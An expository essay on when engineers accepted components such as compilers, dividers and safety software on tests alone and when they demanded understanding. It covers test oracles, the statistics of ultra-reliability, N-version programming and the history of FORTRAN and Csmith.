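# Tested Black Boxes in Engineering: When Practitioners Accepted Them and When They Demanded Understanding

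## What it means to accept a component on tests alone

A programmer who writes code to divide one number by another depends on at least three components that other people made. A library of ready-written routines converts the digits a user types into the binary form the machine works with, and converts the answer back into digits. A compiler translates the code into instructions for a particular processor, whose division circuit does the arithmetic. The programmer has almost certainly read none of the three, and the manufacturer may never have published the circuit's design. The programmer relies on them because other people tested them, a great many programs use them every day, and the answers have so far looked right.

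Engineers call a component a black box when they judge it by its inputs and outputs, without examining its insides. Much of engineering works this way, usually well, but the approach has also failed. In 1994, for example, owners of Intel's Pentium processor learned that it divided certain pairs of numbers incorrectly. After some failures practitioners wanted only another round of tests, but after others they wanted something more, often called "understanding", a word that covers several different requests.

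To judge a component by its inputs and outputs, someone has to decide what counts as an input. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gave the example of a 40-centimetre pendulum whose angle is recorded every quarter-second. When the experimenter releases it from 30 degrees, the next reading is 10 degrees, and the one after that is 24 degrees on the other side. But when the experimenter holds it still at 10 degrees and then releases it, the next reading is 3 degrees. The same position leads to two different results because position alone leaves out how fast the pendulum is moving. Once the observer records both angle and angular velocity, the behaviour becomes predictable. Similarly, when a tester gets two answers from one input, there is another input that nobody recorded, either a setting or something left over from an earlier calculation.

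### Where the term comes from

Early electronic equipment often came in black metal housings. The Wordorigins entry *black box* (2020) collects examples from the 1930s, including the "little black box" of keys that an operator aboard a destroyer used to steer the crewless target ship USS Utah. A 1943 newspaper story described a secret gun sight on the B-17 bomber as a small black box packed with machinery. The gunner, who did not know how the sight worked, twisted a dial and pressed a trigger, and the box did the aiming.

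Wartime radar gave engineers another reason to ignore the insides of components. Galison (2001), in *Pragmatism at War*, describes physicists who joined the American radar effort expecting to solve the equations for the hollow copper parts that carried microwaves. The shapes were far too complicated, and the engineers kept changing them, so each solution would soon have been useless. Radio engineers already avoided calculating how the cardboard in a loudspeaker vibrates by replacing the loudspeaker, on paper, with an "equivalent circuit" that had the same relation of input to output. Theorists on both the American and the Japanese side slowly learned to do the same. In *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), an interview with Sina Najafi, Galison dated the term "black box" to this radar work. According to the Wordorigins entry, a 1949 article in the *Bell System Technical Journal* proposed treating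 the transistor as a black box and determining its performance by electrical measurements at its terminals. Over the next two decades, according to Petrick's *Building the Black Box*, cyberneticians, who studied control and feedback in machines and living things, adopted the idea from electronic engineers and applied it even to the human brain.

Nobody has settled who first used the phrase "black box". Geitz, Vater and Zimmer-Merkle (2020) report two competing stories in *Black Boxes*. Philipp von Hilgers traces the phrase to a sealed black case, protected against unauthorized opening, in which the physicist Edward Bowen carried the magnetron, the key component of a new kind of radar, from Britain to the United States in 1940. In the other story, which Geitz and colleagues find less adventurous and more plausible, the box was named after Harold S. Black, a Bell Laboratories engineer who devised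 a feedback circuit for amplifiers in 1934. They leave open whether the object or the concept came first.

*All Boxes Are Black* points out that the input-output definition of a black box conflicts with the history of devices built to work without revealing their parts to military or commercial rivals, and that people constantly conflate the two senses. The distinction matters because a radar engineer who skipped the field equations lost nothing he wanted, while a customer whose supplier refuses to open the box may very much want to look inside, and has to wonder why the supplier refuses.

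### Specifications, oracles and proofs

A specification states what a component must do for every permitted input. For a routine that squares whole numbers, it might require the routine to return *n*² for every whole number *n* from 0 to 65,535. On a machine that stores results in 32 binary digits, the square of 65,536 does not fit, and a typical routine would return zero. That answer is wrong, but it does not breach the specification, which covers inputs only up to 65,535. Computers cannot store a number like one third exactly, so a specification for division might require the storable number nearest to the true quotient.

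Testing requires some such statement because, as MacIver (2018) points out on his blog, nobody can tell whether software is correct without knowing what it is supposed to do. In practice, people often get by with a rough idea. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that practitioners write test plans but seldom write specifications, let alone formal ones.

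A test oracle is any means of judging whether an output is right. Barr and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. In a later passage, quoted by DevelopSense, Howden wrote that an oracle could be a table, hand-calculated values, simulation results, or an informal description of the design. A printed table of squares would do for the squaring routine. For division, the tester can multiply the quotient by the divisor and check that the result matches the original number, within rounding error. This is a decent check, but if the multiplication runs on the same chip, it relies on another unexamined circuit.

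Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Both definitions refer to a "ground truth" that, they concede, nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes the corresponding mistakes in everyday terms. An unsound oracle leads to a miss, where the tester passes a faulty program, and an incomplete one leads to a false alarm. The paper therefore treats an oracle as a tool that helps a person decide but sometimes misleads them. An oracle may also cover only some cases. A tester can detect a crash without a table of right answers, but the absence of a crash is no evidence that the program's output is right.

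Formal verification replaces the list of checked cases with a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. A computer program has usually checked the proof. Suppose the squaring routine works by adding up odd numbers: 1, then 1 + 3, then 1 + 3 + 5, and so on for *n* steps. A tester would compare the results with the table one at a time. A proof instead shows that the total is right after every step. Before the first step the total is 0, which is 0². If the total after *k* steps is *k*², the next step adds 2*k* + 1, and *k*² + 2*k* + 1 = (*k* + 1)². The routine is therefore correct for every *n* in the permitted range. A tester could try all 65,536 inputs of this routine, but nobody could try every pair of inputs for the division of two 64-bit numbers, so a proof is more useful there.

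The proof shows only that the design meets the specification. If the specification is wrong, or the chip that runs the routine is faulty, the routine can give a wrong answer even though the proof is valid.

### Opaque to whom

The programmer in the opening example does not know how the division circuit works, but its designers did, which is very different from nobody knowing. The philosopher Paul Humphreys accounts for this difference by defining a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) infers from this definition that no system is opaque in itself, and that people in different jobs need to know different things about it. In his example of a bank's system for assessing loans, the teller needs to know what to type in and which output to pass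 on, while the engineer who maintains the system needs to know about the variables in between.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge of a system and whether they could gain it. Under shallow opacity, the users do not know what the system does, but whoever controls it could find out. Under standard opacity, the experts do not know either. Under deep opacity, the experts could not know even with their best efforts. The division circuit is opaque only in the shallow sense.

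The line is harder to draw for large systems. The blog post *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) quotes the MIT engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli, who wondered in 1994 whether anyone knows how their telephone works, if that includes call routing, echo suppression, satellites, repair crews and corporate finance. Presumably no single person does. Several readers replied that this had never been the problem. One argued that an executive who does not read code relies on a chain of people who do, and that someone in the chain understands each part or could recover that understanding with effort. Another had worked on a digital telephone exchange in 1977. The programmers could not work out a century of signalling practice for themselves, so the team borrowed a veteran telephone engineer named George. People went to his office all day to ask what happened next in a sequence of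 signals, and he answered from memory or from his binders.

The readers have the stronger argument, at least for telephones. Even if no one person understands a whole system, somebody may understand each part and can be asked about it when it fails. This arrangement is fragile, since the person who understands a part could retire, but it is different in kind from relying on a component that its own makers cannot explain. Such components existed before machine learning. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites a description of climate models, which people write, as opaque to some degree to their developers as well as their users. Today's clearest examples are opaque AI models. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) counts virtually all systems trained on large datasets as opaque in principle to both developers and users.

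If the makers of a component understand it, they can meet a demand for understanding by disclosing what they know. Otherwise, somebody has to do the research first.

### Four demands

People who were no longer satisfied with a component's tests have asked for four different things.

One is the design rationale, meaning the designers' reasons for their choices. For example, a division circuit may rely on a built-in table of constants. Someone with the complete circuit diagram can read every constant and still not know why the designers chose those values. Often nobody cares, but the reasons become important when the designers might have had a motive to choose badly, such as to leave a backdoor, a weakness put in deliberately and known only to whoever placed it.

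Another is the right to inspect the component, by reading its source code or circuit, or to reproduce it, from a description full enough for a second team to rebuild it and compare results. *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* (2023) makes this kind of demand of scientific software. It calls opaque software without adequate documentation inherently untrustworthy, because users do not know exactly what it does or what its limits are. Inspection can reveal what a component does without revealing why its designers chose that design. Not every user has to inspect the component; most people who value published source code never read it, and rely on competent strangers being able to.

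A request for a proof of correctness is narrower. The proof's writer has to know the design in detail, but its recipient only has to read the specification and trust the proof checker. A user can therefore be sure that a divider meets its specification without knowing how it divides. The proof shows that the constants in the divider's table work, but not why the designers chose them over others that would also have worked.

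People can also ask for better tests: more inputs, harder inputs, a more reliable oracle. This is often the most useful thing to ask for, but it is not a demand for understanding. A tester can run ten million more divisions, find every one correct, and know no more about the circuit than before. Knowledge of the insides can help in choosing the tests. For example, a tester who knows about the table of constants can pick numbers that make the circuit use every entry. But the result is still a list of inputs for which the output was right. People who ask for better tests accept judging a component from outside, but think the earlier tests were too lenient.

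Compilers, floating-point hardware, numerical libraries and cryptographic algorithms have histories long enough to show which of these demands arose, and when. Floating-point hardware is the circuitry that does arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Numerical libraries hold routines for jobs such as solving equations and generating random numbers, and cryptographic algorithms keep messages secret or prove who sent them. The same questions apply to all four: on what evidence did practitioners accept the component, what failed, who noticed, what did people then demand, and what did they get? The question of who noticed is hardest to answer for cryptography. A bad compiler or divider produces a wrong answer, which somebody with a good enough oracle can catch, but a weak cipher may encrypt and decrypt every message correctly, and the first person to notice the weakness may be an attacker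 who is reading the messages.

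## What testing can and cannot establish

A passed test shows that a component gave the right output for one input. To conclude anything about untested inputs, the tester has to assume something about how the tests resemble later use. The usual assumption is that the component fails on a fixed fraction *p* of the inputs it will meet in service, and that the tester draws test inputs independently and at random from those same inputs. One test then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is approximately e⁻ⁿᵖ for small *p*. Since e⁻³ is just under 0.05, a component with failure probability *p* would pass 3/*p* tests in a row less than 5% of the time. A tester who has seen 3/*p* passes and no failures can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true failure probability is below *p*. Claiming this with 99% confidence requires about 4.6/*p*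 passes and no failures.

Showing that a component fails less than once in a thousand uses takes about 3,000 tests, which can be done in an afternoon for most software. Intel estimated that its flawed Pentium would get one in nine billion random divisions wrong, and showing that a chip fails less often than that takes about 27 billion tests. A machine that could perform and check a million divisions a second would finish in seven and a half hours. But a customer doing random divisions at the same rate on the flawed chip would get a wrong answer every two and a half hours on average.

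### One failure in a billion missions

The numbers become hopeless when a single failure could kill people, as Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* in 1993. The two NASA researchers began with an obvious objection, which is that software does not wear out. A program handles a given input correctly or it does not, and it will do the same tomorrow. The randomness comes from the surroundings, which supply inputs in an order nobody can predict, and every so often one of those inputs triggers a fault. If each input has the same small chance *p* of doing so, and the program handles *K* inputs an hour, then the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

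1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵗᵖ

In their main example, Butler and Finelli required at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, so the average time to failure must be at least about 10 billion hours. A program that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in one mission, so *p*, the probability of failure on a single input, can be no higher than about three in a quadrillion (10¹⁵).

If the engineers run several copies of the system at once, the expected time to the first failure is 10 billion hours divided by the number of copies.

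| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli remarked that test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies. The table also understates the test time needed, because one failure is a very poor basis for estimating a rate. By the 3/*p* rule, a failure-free run would have to last three times as long to give 95% confidence, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

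In practice, programmers fix each fault they find and continue testing, and failures become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to that history to estimate the failure rate of the latest version, which nobody has yet tested for long. Butler and Finelli tried this on earlier data from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line fits this decline fairly well, with each fix cutting the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required probability of three in a quadrillion after programmers had removed 23 bugs.

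According to the model, the 23rd bug shows up about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight for another eleven powers of ten beyond the data.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same year by a different route, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a reasonable person should believe after watching a system run for *T* hours without failure. If that person initially treated every failure rate as equally likely, they should put the chance of the system surviving another *t* hours at *T*/(*T* + *t*). After a thousand hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another thousand and one chance in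 eleven of lasting another ten thousand. A few years of testing could make someone confident of a billion hours only if they were nearly convinced beforehand, in which case the tests contributed very little. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers did build such a system, "we would not know of our achievement" until after a great deal of operational use (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, 2022).

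Daniels and Tudor think this is too pessimistic. Aviation authorities rely on DO-178, a standard for how developers should write and check software, rather than asking for a measured failure rate. By 2021 there were 27,012 commercial jets in service, and Daniels and Tudor knew of no passenger aircraft lost because software developed to the 1992 version of the standard had failed to implement its requirements. This record is impressive, but it hardly refutes Littlewood and Strigini, because it comes from nearly thirty years of operational use. It also excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software correctly followed a requirement that made it push the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor therefore want better requirements, and formal verification wherever it is feasible.

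### Proven in use

Customers can run a component for more hours than any laboratory could. A hundred thousand copies in continuous service accumulate 3 billion hours in less than three and a half years. Engineers call a component "proven in use" when they argue that it is reliable because it has run long enough without a recorded failure.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, allows such arguments under certain conditions. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. At level 4, a function that operates continuously must have a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100 million per hour. An annex lists how much failure-free history would justify each level. According to Daniels and Tudor's reproduction of it, level 4 requires 3 billion hours at 95% confidence and level 3 requires 300 million. These figures match the 3/*p* rule applied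 to the lowest failure rate in each level's range.

Besides the operating hours, a supplier making this claim needs a documented and stable operating history, an operating environment that matches the new one, no significant design change during the period, and a record of classified and investigated field failures, according to Cristal Standards (2026), a consultancy. The 61508 Association (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding" and says the user also needs a formal data collection system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. If the earlier conditions of use differ at all from the new ones, the claimant must also supply analysis and testing, according to guidance from Omron, an industrial automation manufacturer. IEC (2016) issued a separate specification for reusing existing programs in safety functions because software raised additional questions.

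Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalled being asked to evaluate a supplier's claim for the US nuclear regulator. A company and its partner wanted to use their software in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. One copy running non-stop for fifty years would accumulate about 438,000 hours. At 95% confidence, that supports a claim of less than one failure in 146,000 hours, which falls within level 1. Reaching even the most lenient rate in level 4 would take almost seven hundred such copies, all running without a failure.

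A log with no failures in it may also be wrong, because failures can go unnoticed or unrecorded, and the calculation depends on how many happened. If operators report only one failure in ten, the failure rate that such a log supports is ten times higher than the calculated one. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) therefore makes perfect failure detection a condition of using the method, and this includes detecting failures hidden by other failures.

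Changed use is harder to guard against. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. The customer may not know the combination, although the maintainers do. The old records cover only normal operation, so the combination never appears in them. If the new installation occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though its inputs otherwise match the old ones. In another of their cases, a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with a good GPS signal would never have revealed the dependence.

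Daniels and Tudor point out that any change to the software restarts the count of operating hours, unless someone can justify keeping the old data. They compare a program that ran 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had all ten faults fixed. Neither has a known fault, but they would expect more failures from the repaired one. If the rule is applied strictly, a product that is updated every month has very little operating history to count.

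Daniels and Tudor go further and argue that treating software failures as random is usually a mistake. One of their examples is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and fails when the counter wraps round to zero. After 65,535 successful runs, a tester using the 3/*p* rule could be 95% confident that the program fails less than once in about 21,800 runs, but the next run is certain to fail. Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run correctly for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020.

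These examples are sound, but they show what happens when the method's assumptions are false. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that anyone using the method must first show that its assumptions are true. Nothing left over from one run may affect the next, and the chance of failure must stay constant. They think some nuclear protection systems qualify because they return to the same starting state after each use. But an operating system almost never receives the same sequence of inputs twice between start-up and shut-down, so they see no practical way to show that its future use will match its past. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumptions may hold for a simple interlock with no memory. The two sides disagree mostly about how often real software meets the conditions, and they agree that engineers who just "put in the numbers" will usually get a meaningless answer. Ladkin and Littlewood add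 that an assessor usually also needs to know the software's internal design, which requires inspecting it.

### Independently written versions

N-version programming is a way to avoid the enormous test times. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Testing can establish a failure rate of one in a million, so engineers could test each version and, assuming independence, calculate the reliability of the whole system. By the same reasoning, a tester can use two versions as an easy test oracle, running one input through both and treating disagreement as a sign of error. This is called differential testing, and it later proved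 useful for finding faults in compilers.

Both uses depend on the versions failing on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s, and *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the results. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same requirements. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, evaluate fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared all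 241 output values for each case with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

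Knight and Leveson found that about half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles when the specification called for comparing the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but not in the limited precision of the machine. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working separately make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

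Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They complained of classroom programmers, a small problem, inadequate testing and a "casual programming process". A more disciplined process, they argued, would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted them had counted identical faults and had never tested whether the programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA project with 20 programs, which included one of the critics, had also found that failures were not independent.

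Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this exchange. Their critics fairly objected that the experiment used students and a small problem, and Knight and Leveson had themselves said that the result might not extend to other programs. But the critics had no measurements showing independence anywhere. Voting still helped in the experiment, where the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly forty.

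For the most critical systems, such an experiment could show that versions fail together too often, but not that joint failures are rare enough. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for a hundred years, see no joint failure, assume the versions fail independently, and calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

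AI models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and researchers have gone back to the question of whether separately written programs fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 69 combinations of AI coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Running the programs in groups of three and taking the majority answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, although more than half of the failures of programs run singly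 came from one bad version that any two good ones would outvote.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader study of 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among three versions gave 43% of the improvement it would have given if the versions had failed independently. The figure was below 30% when all the versions came from the same model.

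### Where testing is enough

These arguments concern very rare failures among more inputs than anyone could try. If a tester can try every input, the statistics are unnecessary. A routine that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer running a million tests a second can try them all in 72 minutes. If the oracle judges every output correctly and the routine keeps no memory between calls, the tester then knows the routine is correct for every input on that machine. But exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input pairs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion a second.

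Testing can also show that a system meets a modest reliability target, which is enough for plenty of useful equipment. If a shutdown system may fail on no more than one in 10,000 of the occasions when a plant needs it, its makers need 46,000 realistic demands without a failure for 99% confidence. At one minute per simulated demand, that takes 32 days. For a system that runs continuously and may fail once in 100,000 hours, testing a hundred copies could supply the evidence for 95% confidence in about four months.

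Even an extreme reliability target can be tested if the system receives inputs rarely enough. In Butler and Finelli's formula, the expected test time is *RKt*/*P*, where *R* is the time one test takes, *K* the number of inputs per hour in service, *t* the length of the mission in hours and *P* the permitted chance of failure per mission. They allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and assumed that each test took a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second then needs 1.14 million years of testing. At one input an hour, the time falls to 32 years, and at one a month, to 16 days.

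Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help much with the systems that worried them. Slow systems usually do more computing for each input, which makes each test longer, and someone still has to check each answer. The tester also cannot choose how often inputs arrive, and a digital flight-control system needs about ten inputs a second or more.

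## How programmers came to trust compilers

To see what a compiler does, take a line of C, the language in which programmers write most operating systems:

```c
y |= 255;
```

The variable *y* holds 32 binary digits. The line sets the last eight of them to 1 and leaves the other 24 alone. The obvious translation has three steps: fetch *y* from memory, set the eight digits, and put the result back. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, show the single instruction that a good compiler for a PC may produce instead:

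```
movb $-1, y
```

This instruction writes eight 1s (the binary form of −1) over the last byte of *y* without fetching anything. It is still in assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions. The processor receives seven bytes, which in hexadecimal are C6 05, four bytes for the location of *y*, and FF.

Compiler writers call such shortcuts optimizations. Each is safe only under certain conditions, which the compiler has to check. Yang and colleagues found that a version of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, sometimes took a similar shortcut even though another instruction had changed the variable first. This is a miscompilation, in which the compiler silently produces machine code that does not do what the source program specifies. The programmer cannot find the error by reading the C line, because the line is correct.

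### FORTRAN and the fear of slow programs

Before 1954, almost all programmers wrote in machine or assembly language. In late 1953 John Backus of IBM proposed the system that became FORTRAN, which would let scientists and engineers program the company's new 704 computer in something close to ordinary algebra. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), Backus recalled that programmers of the time did not believe a machine could write efficient programs. They had good reason for doubt, because earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten.

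Earlier automatic programming systems spent most of their time in routines for floating-point arithmetic, which the early machines lacked in hardware, so nobody noticed how inefficient the rest of the generated code was. The IBM 704 had floating-point circuits that did this arithmetic about ten times faster, which would make any waste elsewhere obvious. Backus and his colleagues believed that if FORTRAN turned a reasonable scientific program into one that ran only half as fast as a hand-written version, customers might well reject it. They therefore regarded the language as the easy part and put most of their effort into optimization.

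In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues gave five or six talks about their planned FORTRAN compiler to customers who had ordered an IBM 704. They wanted objections but got almost none. Most listeners had heard too many glowing descriptions of bad systems to take this one seriously, and they particularly disbelieved that it would produce efficient programs. The team also told them the compiler would be ready in about six months, and kept giving that estimate until they shipped it in April 1957.

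Customers had a strong reason to hope the promise was true. According to Backus, a computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer. The computer also spent a quarter to a half of its time on debugging, so programming and debugging together could account for three-quarters of the centre's running costs.

Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that users had found FORTRAN programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones. One FORTRAN statement produced seven machine instructions on average. The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records, found that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language. In an April 1958 survey of 26 sites with an IBM 704, more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. Backus and Heising (1964), in *FORTRAN*, added that the compiler's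 output usually compared well in speed with hand-written code, provided that the user wrote loops with the DO statement and avoided unnecessary computation.

These figures come from the people who made FORTRAN, but a customer's account supports them. George Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at General Motors Research when FORTRAN arrived, said in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that the big unknown beforehand was how much computer time translating and running the programs would take. By the end of 1957, after eight months, FORTRAN accounted for 40% of the load on the laboratory's 704. Programming effort had fallen by a factor of five to ten, and the total cost of a typical job, including computer time, had fallen by a factor of two and a half. In the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, an audience member asked Backus in 1978 why such a sceptical profession had accepted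 FORTRAN so fast, and he answered that there were many reasons but it was mainly economics.

### What the first users checked

There is some truth in the common claim that early programmers trusted compilers only after reading the machine code they produced. Ryckman remembered that it was "great sport in those days" to scan the generated program and either marvel at the compiler or question its sanity. IBM made this reading possible by letting the compiler produce symbolic output as well as ready-to-run code. Programmers could alter the symbolic version and then assemble it. The Software Preservation Group's *History of FORTRAN and FORTRAN II* lists a document from around 1958 that shows a FORTRAN program for inverting a matrix and the assembly code generated from it.

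But Ryckman described reading the code as a pastime, and he did not say that General Motors required anyone to read it before relying on it. His figures covered cost, programming effort and workload. Checking every instruction by hand would also have used up much of the time the compiler saved. Ryckman put the practical limit for a program in the first version at 300 to 400 statements, which at seven instructions each makes up to 2,800 instructions, many of them in an unexpected order.

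The most careful readers of compiled code on record were the people who wrote the Fortran compiler. *Transcript of Presentation*, a 1978 talk by Backus, describes how the team began to get fragments of compiled programs in the summer and autumn of 1956. The compiler had often rearranged a calculation so drastically that they assumed it had made an error, until they studied the code and realized it was correct. The same DO statement might produce no instructions in one program and many scattered instructions in another. Some of these changes surprised even the people who had written the relevant part of the compiler.

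Those people could still explain the results. One to three people wrote each of the compiler's six sections, and Backus recalled who could explain each kind of transformation. Sheldon Best, who wrote one of the hardest sections, returned to MIT before anyone had finished debugging it. Two colleagues, David Sayre and Richard Goldberg, had to study and diagram his work until they understood it well enough to finish the job. The compiler could be a black box to customers, but someone at IBM either understood each part or could learn to.

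Customers could also inspect the compiler's code. Soon after the release, IBM sent every site a listing of the entire compiler, a volume four or five inches thick that the team called the "Tome". According to the Software Preservation Group, John Van Gardner, an IBM engineer stationed at Lockheed Aircraft in Georgia, obtained a listing on microfilm to track down a hardware fault.

Users mostly ran programs and looked at the results. The first customers to try the finished compiler had little choice. In April 1957 Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory received an unlabelled box of about 2,000 punched cards with no instructions. Herbert Bright and his colleagues guessed that it was the FORTRAN compiler, loaded the cards and fed in a test program. The machine printed an error message about a missing comma. They added the comma and tried again, and the machine printed 28 pages of results, which were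 correct except for a few layout errors.

Backus suspected that Bettis did not have such a trouble-free run again for a long time. Until late that summer, customers reported errors by telegram, letter and telephone, and IBM mailed correction cards to every site. Ryckman mentioned "many translation errors" but also called FORTRAN a major success. Users evidently could accept a compiler with errors as long as they noticed the errors when they occurred and had someone who would fix them.

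In the popular history *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, Haldar writes that programmers also resisted compilers because they feared losing control over the machine. Some probably did fear this, but Haldar's blog post quotes or names nobody who made the objection, and it presents the 1958 survey of 26 sites as a finding about all code running on IBM computers. The recollections of Backus and Ryckman support a simpler account, in which programmers doubted the speed of compiled code, measured it, and changed their minds.

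### Validation suites

IBM's customers had one FORTRAN compiler and could telephone the people who wrote it. Once many companies were selling compilers for the same language, buyers needed a way to tell whether each one followed the language's rules. The usual method was a validation suite, a fixed collection of test programs with known results. The United States government began testing COBOL compilers this way in the 1970s. In the early 1980s the Department of Defense held a trademark on the name Ada and let companies use it only for compilers that had passed the official suite.

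The people who write such a suite deal with the oracle problem by working out the answers in advance. Many of the programs perform a calculation, compare the result with the value the language standard requires, and print "passed" or "failed". Others contain deliberate mistakes, and the compiler passes if it rejects them. These tests are a good way to discover that a compiler lacks a feature or that its developers misread a rule.

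A test suite is a much weaker way to estimate how often a compiler will go wrong on other programs. The 3/*p* rule does not apply, because experts choose the suite's programs individually, usually to test a single language rule, and the developers can keep fixing the compiler until every program passes. After that, another pass mainly shows that nobody has broken anything the suite covers. Optimizers tend to fail on unusual combinations of features, and there are far too many of these for anyone to write down.

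Measuring how much of a compiler's code a test suite runs does not show whether the suite will catch its errors, because a test can run a faulty line without supplying the values that make it fail. Yang and colleagues found that the standard C tests for GCC, the other leading open-source compiler, ran 75.1% of the lines in its source code. Adding 10,000 randomly generated programs raised the figure only to 75.6%. Yet random programs of the same kind exposed dozens of errors in GCC that its own tests had missed.

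### Csmith

Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah spent three years using their tool Csmith to generate random programs for differential testing of compilers.

Finding bugs by comparing C compilers is difficult because two correct compilers are allowed to disagree. The 1999 standard for the language describes 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour", after which a program has no meaning and the compiler may do anything. One of them is adding 1 to the largest signed integer. The standard also describes 52 kinds of "unspecified behaviour", where the compiler may choose among several options, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. Yang and colleagues give an example of undefined behaviour in which GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all treated the expression `(x+1)>x` as always true, yet also computed the largest integer plus one as the most negative integer. The two results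 contradict each other, but neither violates the standard. If a test program relied on undefined or unspecified behaviour, a disagreement between compilers would not prove that any of them had a bug.

Every program Csmith generates must therefore have exactly one meaning. Csmith builds each program piece by piece, choosing a kind of statement or expression at random from a table of probabilities and filtering out choices that would make no sense at that point. It then fills in variables and functions, creating new ones if needed, and works out which memory locations the new fragment might read, change or point to. If the fragment could cause undefined behaviour, Csmith discards it and tries again. Some undefined behaviour depends on values known only when the program runs, so Csmith also inserts checks, for example around any addition that might overflow. When the generated program finishes,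 it combines the values of its global variables into a single number, a checksum, and prints it.

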